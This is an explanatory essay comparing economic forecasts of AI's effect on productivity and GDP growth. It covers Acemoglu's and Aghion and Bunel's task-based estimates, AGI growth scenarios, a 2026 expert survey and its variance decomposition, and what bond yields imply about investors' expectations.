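1. Tasks exposed to AI, meaning that it could greatly shorten the time they take, make up 19.9% of GDP.
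2. Firms will find AI worth using for 23% of those tasks within ten years. The affected share of GDP is therefore 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6%.
3. AI saves 27% of labour costs on these tasks, and labour is 57% of their total cost. The saving is 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4%.
4. TFP rises by 4.6% × 15.4% = 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07% a year.

Acemoglu then lowered his estimate of the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expected smaller savings in work that depends more on context. His estimate has hardly changed since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports it as roughly 0.55%.

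### How Aghion and Bunel got a figure ten times larger

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks for which AI is worth using | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
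| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

The largest change is in exposure. Acemoglu's figure comes from ratings of individual tasks, while the 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. That study did not measure shares of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed share of GDP would be similar. A broader definition of exposure probably also includes tasks on which AI saves less, but they applied the higher saving to all exposed tasks.

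Aghion and Bunel's change to the second input is easier to defend. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth using for only that share of suitable tasks at current costs. Acemoglu kept the share constant for ten years. They let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises it to about 50%. If costs fell by 50% a year, it would reach about 80%.

The estimated savings come from a few experiments. Acemoglu averaged a 40% gain for professionals doing writing tasks and a 14% gain for customer-service staff. Aghion and Bunel used 25% for the customer-service staff, whose gains had grown after the first month, and added a study in which programmers gained 56%. Both calculations treat a productivity gain as an equal cut in costs, which makes the results somewhat too high, because a worker who produces 40% more costs only 29% less per unit of output.

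Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth with the lowest inputs they consider plausible, and 1.24 with the highest. They leave out AI's effect on research, so the true figure could be larger. They also warn that a few dominant companies could keep out competitors and reduce the gains.

### What has happened to the inputs since 2024

The price of AI has fallen by 40% to 92% a year, according to the estimates compared earlier, which is faster than the 22% a year that Aghion and Bunel assumed for computing. This points to a profitable share nearer 80% than 50%. But firms also pay to adapt AI to their work and check the results, and those costs may not fall as quickly. Exposure has probably risen too, because the ratings behind Acemoglu's figure date from 2023 and AI can now complete much longer tasks.

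There is less evidence that the saving per task has grown. Demirer and colleagues found a 30% rise in software releases, which is equivalent to a 23% saving per release, below Acemoglu's 27%.

Combining 60% exposure, an 80% profitable share, a 23% saving and the same labour share gives a TFP gain of 6.3% over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year. This is close to Aghion and Bunel's result, but it uses their exposure figure and a saving measured only in software. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one that Anthropic derived from records of how people use its models. Both estimates use the same formula, but Anthropic's range is 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. People choose which tasks to give an AI, so usage records probably overstate the saving on an average exposed task.

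The formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever its inputs. If AI made all the labour in 60% of the economy free, the gain would be 0.60 × 0.57 = 34%, or about 3 percentage points a year for ten years. Larger forecasts depend on AI speeding up research or letting machines multiply without extra workers.

### Forecasts of around one point a year

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect on productivity growth from the effects of electricity and computers. European labour productivity grew 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 and 3.1% in 1921–32, when electricity was spreading through industry. American labour productivity growth rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–95 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, as computers spread. If AI matches electricity, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and if it matches computers, it will add 0.8. Either gain will last only until firms have finished adopting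 AI.

The comparison assumes that AI is as important as electricity or computing, so it does not independently show how large AI's effect will be. Its result is closer to their other estimate than it looks, however, because the historical figures are for labour productivity, which rises by about 1.5 times as much as TFP once firms have invested in extra capital. Their 0.68 points of TFP therefore correspond to about 1.0 points of labour productivity.

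*Miracle or Myth*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), allows for links between industries. It estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) and 0.4 to 0.9 points to annual growth in labour productivity. Cheaper inputs spread the gains from one industry to others, but Baumol's cost disease reduces the total as industries with slow productivity growth take a larger share of spending.

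Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and his co-authors estimate AI's effect on growth from firms' investment in software, data and other intangible assets. Their central estimate is up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to a notice of his talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

Forecasters agree partly because some borrow others' assumptions. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), collects 14 forecasts and their assumptions. It lists an extra 2.5 percentage points of growth for the Bank for International Settlements, but the bank's economists assumed a 1.5-point rise in productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs and a 2023 paper by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. The bank's model shows how such a rise would spread through the economy, so it is not further evidence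 that the rise will happen.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) consider AI that can eventually do everything people can, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rank tasks by complexity, measured as the computing power needed to perform them. AI can automate every task up to some level of complexity, and that level rises steadily as AI improves.

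The outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. If people can always move on to harder tasks, growth stays ordinary. If the finite power of the human brain sets a limit, machines eventually reach it. If that takes 20 years, growth rises about tenfold, to 18% a year. If it takes five years, growth rises to 19% a year, which doubles output about every four years.

Wages first rise with automation, because workers have more machines to help with the remaining tasks. Once machines can replace nearly all workers, labour is no longer scarce and wages fall, by about 85% in the 20-year scenario. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's overview of the scenarios, adds that wages could fall even without full automation if machines take over tasks faster than the economy accumulates capital.

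These results follow from assumptions about technology, and Korinek and Suh do not say how likely each scenario is. By the earlier formula for a fully automated economy, if machines were no more productive than today's, 18% growth would require reinvesting 58% of output.

### Where the 30% comes from

The highest figure comes from GATE, a model built at Epoch AI. It combines task automation, semi-endogenous growth (in which ideas get harder to find), and AI development driven by computing power. With its default settings, it projects that world output will be growing 30% a year by 2035.

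GATE assumes that a planner invests whatever is best for households in the long run. In the model, the best AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, while five of the largest American technology companies together spent about $450 billion on all capital projects that year. The economy has therefore already departed from the model's path. Ege Erdil, the lead author, said he did not expect 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years.

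Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding obstacles such as labour frictions and nervous investors slowed growth in the model less than its builders expected. It concludes that nobody should be highly confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it is impossible. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth* cites bolder views from two people at the AI company Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, forecasts growth of 10% to 15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advises planning for yearly doublings in the 2030s.

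The main forecasts are hard to compare because they measure different things.

| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US TFP over ten years |
| OECD | 0.25–0.6 | US TFP over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | TFP over ten years |
| Haskel | up to 1 | US labour productivity in the long run |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | US labour productivity for ten years after widespread adoption |
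| Korinek and Suh | about 16 | Output growth of 18% after full automation |
| GATE | about 27 | World output growth of 30% by 2035 |

The last two entries are lower than the usually quoted 18% and 30% because those are total growth rates, which include about 2 or 3 points of growth that would have occurred anyway.

### The 2026 survey

Official forecasts are far below the larger predictions. A March 2026 comparison covered nine government, international and private projections of average US GDP growth in 2025–29. The White House budget office projected 2.8%, and the others ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%. For 2045–49, the Congressional Budget Office projects 1.3% and the OECD projects 1.6%.

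*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports what experts expect when they consider AI explicitly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. About 3% of the experts contacted completed it, and only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region to make them more representative.

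The respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people.

| Scenario | Examples | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; robotaxis drive wherever people can | 47.4% |
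| Rapid | AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%. The best models can now complete about half of METR's week-long tasks, which is more than the software example in the slow scenario but less than the "almost all" in the moderate one. The scenarios also cover robots and creative work.

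Respondents then forecast average yearly GDP growth over the five years ending in 2030 and the five years ending in 2050, both overall and assuming rapid progress. These are the median answers, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

| Group | 2030 overall | 2050 overall | 2030 if progress is rapid | 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
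| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is about a percentage point above the official projections for the late 2040s, though it looks like ordinary growth. If growth follows their rapid-progress forecast, the economy will be 25% larger in 2050 than under their overall forecast.

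GDP growth also doesn't capture the whole effect they expect. Assuming rapid progress, their median forecast is that labour productivity will grow by 4.0% a year in 2050, faster than GDP, because they expect fewer people to work. They expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55.0%, with AI causing roughly half of that fall. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71%. Of six possible policies, they most favoured retraining, which 72% supported. Only 14% supported guaranteed jobs, compared with 57% of the public.

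A median forecast of 3.5% is compatible with taking much faster growth seriously, because the upper tail of the forecasts is wide. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual distributions, so the result reflects disagreement among the economists as well as each one's uncertainty. The 90th percentile of this pooled distribution for 2050 under rapid progress was 8.4%. For the AI experts it was 10%, the level at which the researchers had capped the figures.

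Economists mostly attributed their modest median forecasts to slow adoption, ageing, political conflict, and shortages of energy and chips. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, adds that several doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. Weak links imply a similarly modest effect on growth. The 35% gain calculated earlier for unlimited productivity in half the economy would add 1.2 percentage points to annual growth if spread over 25 years. The economists' slow and rapid forecasts for 2050 differ by 1.5 points.

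Karger and colleagues mention that respondents may also have stayed too close to the past because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question.

### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In the passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he attributes the differences mainly to how capable forecasters expect AI to become, rather than to their views on its present effects, the speed of adoption, or how easily AI services replace human ones.

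His collection contains some good evidence for this. Korinek co-wrote both the 2023 forecast of 2.8 extra points a year and the 2024 scenario with 18% growth. The forecast assumes that AI makes people who do mental work 30% more productive, while the scenario assumes it can replace them.

Karger and colleagues tested the claim on their respondents by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. The method has three steps:

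1. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, overall and for rapid progress.
2. Using the probability each person gave to rapid progress, they worked out the distribution that the same person's answers implied for slow and moderate progress combined.
3. They pooled everyone's distributions and divided the total variance into four parts.

The table shows the results for economists' forecasts of GDP growth.

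| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between forecasters. Differences over AI's economic effects account for about 50 times as much of the disagreement as differences over its capability.

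A second survey supports the same conclusion. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put similar questions to another group of economists. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but their median forecast for growth in 2030 under rapid progress was slightly lower, at 3.0% compared with 3.3%.

The small figure for capability is partly a matter of arithmetic. Disagreement over which scenario will occur affects a growth forecast only as much as the scenarios differ in growth:

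disagreement due to capability = spread of probabilities × gap in growth between scenarios

The published variances imply that the probabilities economists assign to rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and that economists expect growth in 2030 to be only about 1 point higher if progress is rapid. Multiplying the two gives 0.08 points of disagreement about growth from their differing probabilities, compared with about 0.6 points from their differing views on growth within each scenario.

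If everyone agreed with Korinek and Suh that the advanced scenario would raise growth by 16 percentage points, the same spread of probabilities would produce differences of about 1.3 points in growth forecasts, and capability would be the main source of disagreement. This happens once the expected growth effect reaches about 7 points. Cunningham can therefore be right about people who expect AGI to transform growth, while Karger and colleagues are right about economists who expect it to add about one point.

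This does not fully reconcile them. The AI experts in the survey differed from the economists more about AI's effects than about its progress. They gave rapid progress a median probability of 15%, compared with the economists' 10%, but expected it to bring growth of 5.3% in 2050, compared with the economists' 3.5%. But these experts are not the people forecasting 30% growth, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss the most extreme views.

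Some disagreement about capability also remains within each scenario. Under rapid progress, one respondent may imagine robots that can do nearly every job, and another may imagine excellent software with clumsy robots. The method counts any difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios has the same effect, but it probably explains only about a tenth of the disagreement within scenarios, because economists' median forecasts for the two in 2030 differ by just 0.6 points.

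The difference between "most tasks" and "all tasks" matters more. The rapid scenario describes AI that outperforms people at most tasks, while Korinek and Suh's fast growth requires AI that can do all of them. In models with weak links, whether growth is modest or explosive depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Two people who give different forecasts for the same scenario may therefore seem to disagree about economics when they actually disagree about what AI can do.

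People may also struggle to accept such a premise fully. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that after two years of work on the economics of AI, he had never really asked what would happen if computers could do everything people can. Now that he has, he thinks "things would go bananas". Some survey respondents may not have followed the assumption through either.

### What interest rates imply

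Financial markets offer another kind of forecast, because investors lose money if they are wrong. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up interest rates. The standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption per person

Here θ (theta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If impatience is 1% a year and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%.

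In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They pointed out that fear of human extinction should also raise interest rates, because people save less if they don't expect to live to spend the money. Long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome. Halperin later co-wrote the 2026 survey.

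The argument counts strongly against the view that explosive growth is nearly certain, but only weakly against the view that there is a modest chance of it. Suppose consumption per person grows 2% a year for ten years, then either 2% or 20% a year for the next twenty. With the same impatience and θ, the average yearly return on a 30-year inflation-protected bond would be as follows.

| Probability of the jump | Real 30-year yield |
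|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

A bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which its owner would value the payment most. If growth became explosive, everyone would be rich and the payment would hardly matter, so a 10% chance of explosive growth raises the yield by only a third of a percentage point. Government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy can easily move it more. American 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in 2025. This is evidence against a widespread belief among investors that explosive growth is likely within 15 years, but we cannot tell from the yield whether they see a 10% chance or none.

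In a 2025 paper, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at changes in yields instead of their level. Long-term yields moved noticeably around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, so bond investors were apparently taking AI into account. But on average yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, that means investors had lowered their growth forecasts or come to think extreme outcomes less likely.

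The fall has other possible explanations. Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more, which lowers interest rates even if they expect the economy to boom. There have also been few major releases, and other news affected bonds in the same weeks.

The link between GDP and interest rates could also weaken if AI creates many desirable new goods. An extra dollar would then stay valuable even to people who had become much richer, so they would still want to save. Inferring expected growth from interest rates therefore requires assumptions about how people value money. Interest rates are still useful evidence of what investors expect, though investors can be wrong.

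### How to compare and judge forecasts

A growth forecast needs a stated measure, because the same scenario gives different figures for different measures. In the OECD's estimates, an extra 0.6 percentage points a year of TFP growth corresponds to an extra 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

The forecast period matters because adoption raises growth only temporarily. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points apply to the ten years after widespread adoption, not the ten years after its report. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American research group, expects AI's contribution to growth to peak at 0.2 points in 2032 and then decline. It forecasts a total gain of 3.7% by 2075, whereas extending the peak rate to that year would give about 10%.

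Forecasters should also say whether they assume AI can do most tasks or all of them. Acemoglu's estimate covers savings on a limited set of existing tasks, so it cannot refute a forecast about machines that do all work. Economists at the International Monetary Fund who applied his method to Europe looked only five years ahead, because the method does not capture longer-term transformation.

Current data can test some of these forecasts much better than others. Acemoglu's forecast corresponds to a gain of about 0.1 percentage points a year in labour productivity growth, which would take nearly 800 years of data to detect by the earlier formula for a change in trend. Aghion and Bunel's forecast of about 1 point would take around eight years. An extra 16 points would be obvious within a quarter, but only after the increase had begun.

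AI's effect on productivity may show up in differences between industries before it shows up in national totals. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), found that industries using more AI had contributed more to the recent pickup in productivity, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The link became more than twice as strong when he left out retail, where productivity had risen a lot with little use of AI. He warns against relying on that result, because an analyst who drops inconvenient cases can find a pattern in almost anything. He also notes that hidden investment can hold down measured productivity for more than a decade, so weak figures in 2026 would not refute a forecast for 2050.

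A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition comes true. If AI progress by 2030 is moderate, growth of 2.6% would match the economists' median for that scenario but would not test their forecast for rapid progress. Even their 2030 figures are averages for 2025 to 2029. If growth averages 2.5% in the first two of those years, it would have to average 3.8% in the other three to reach the 3.3% they expect under rapid progress.
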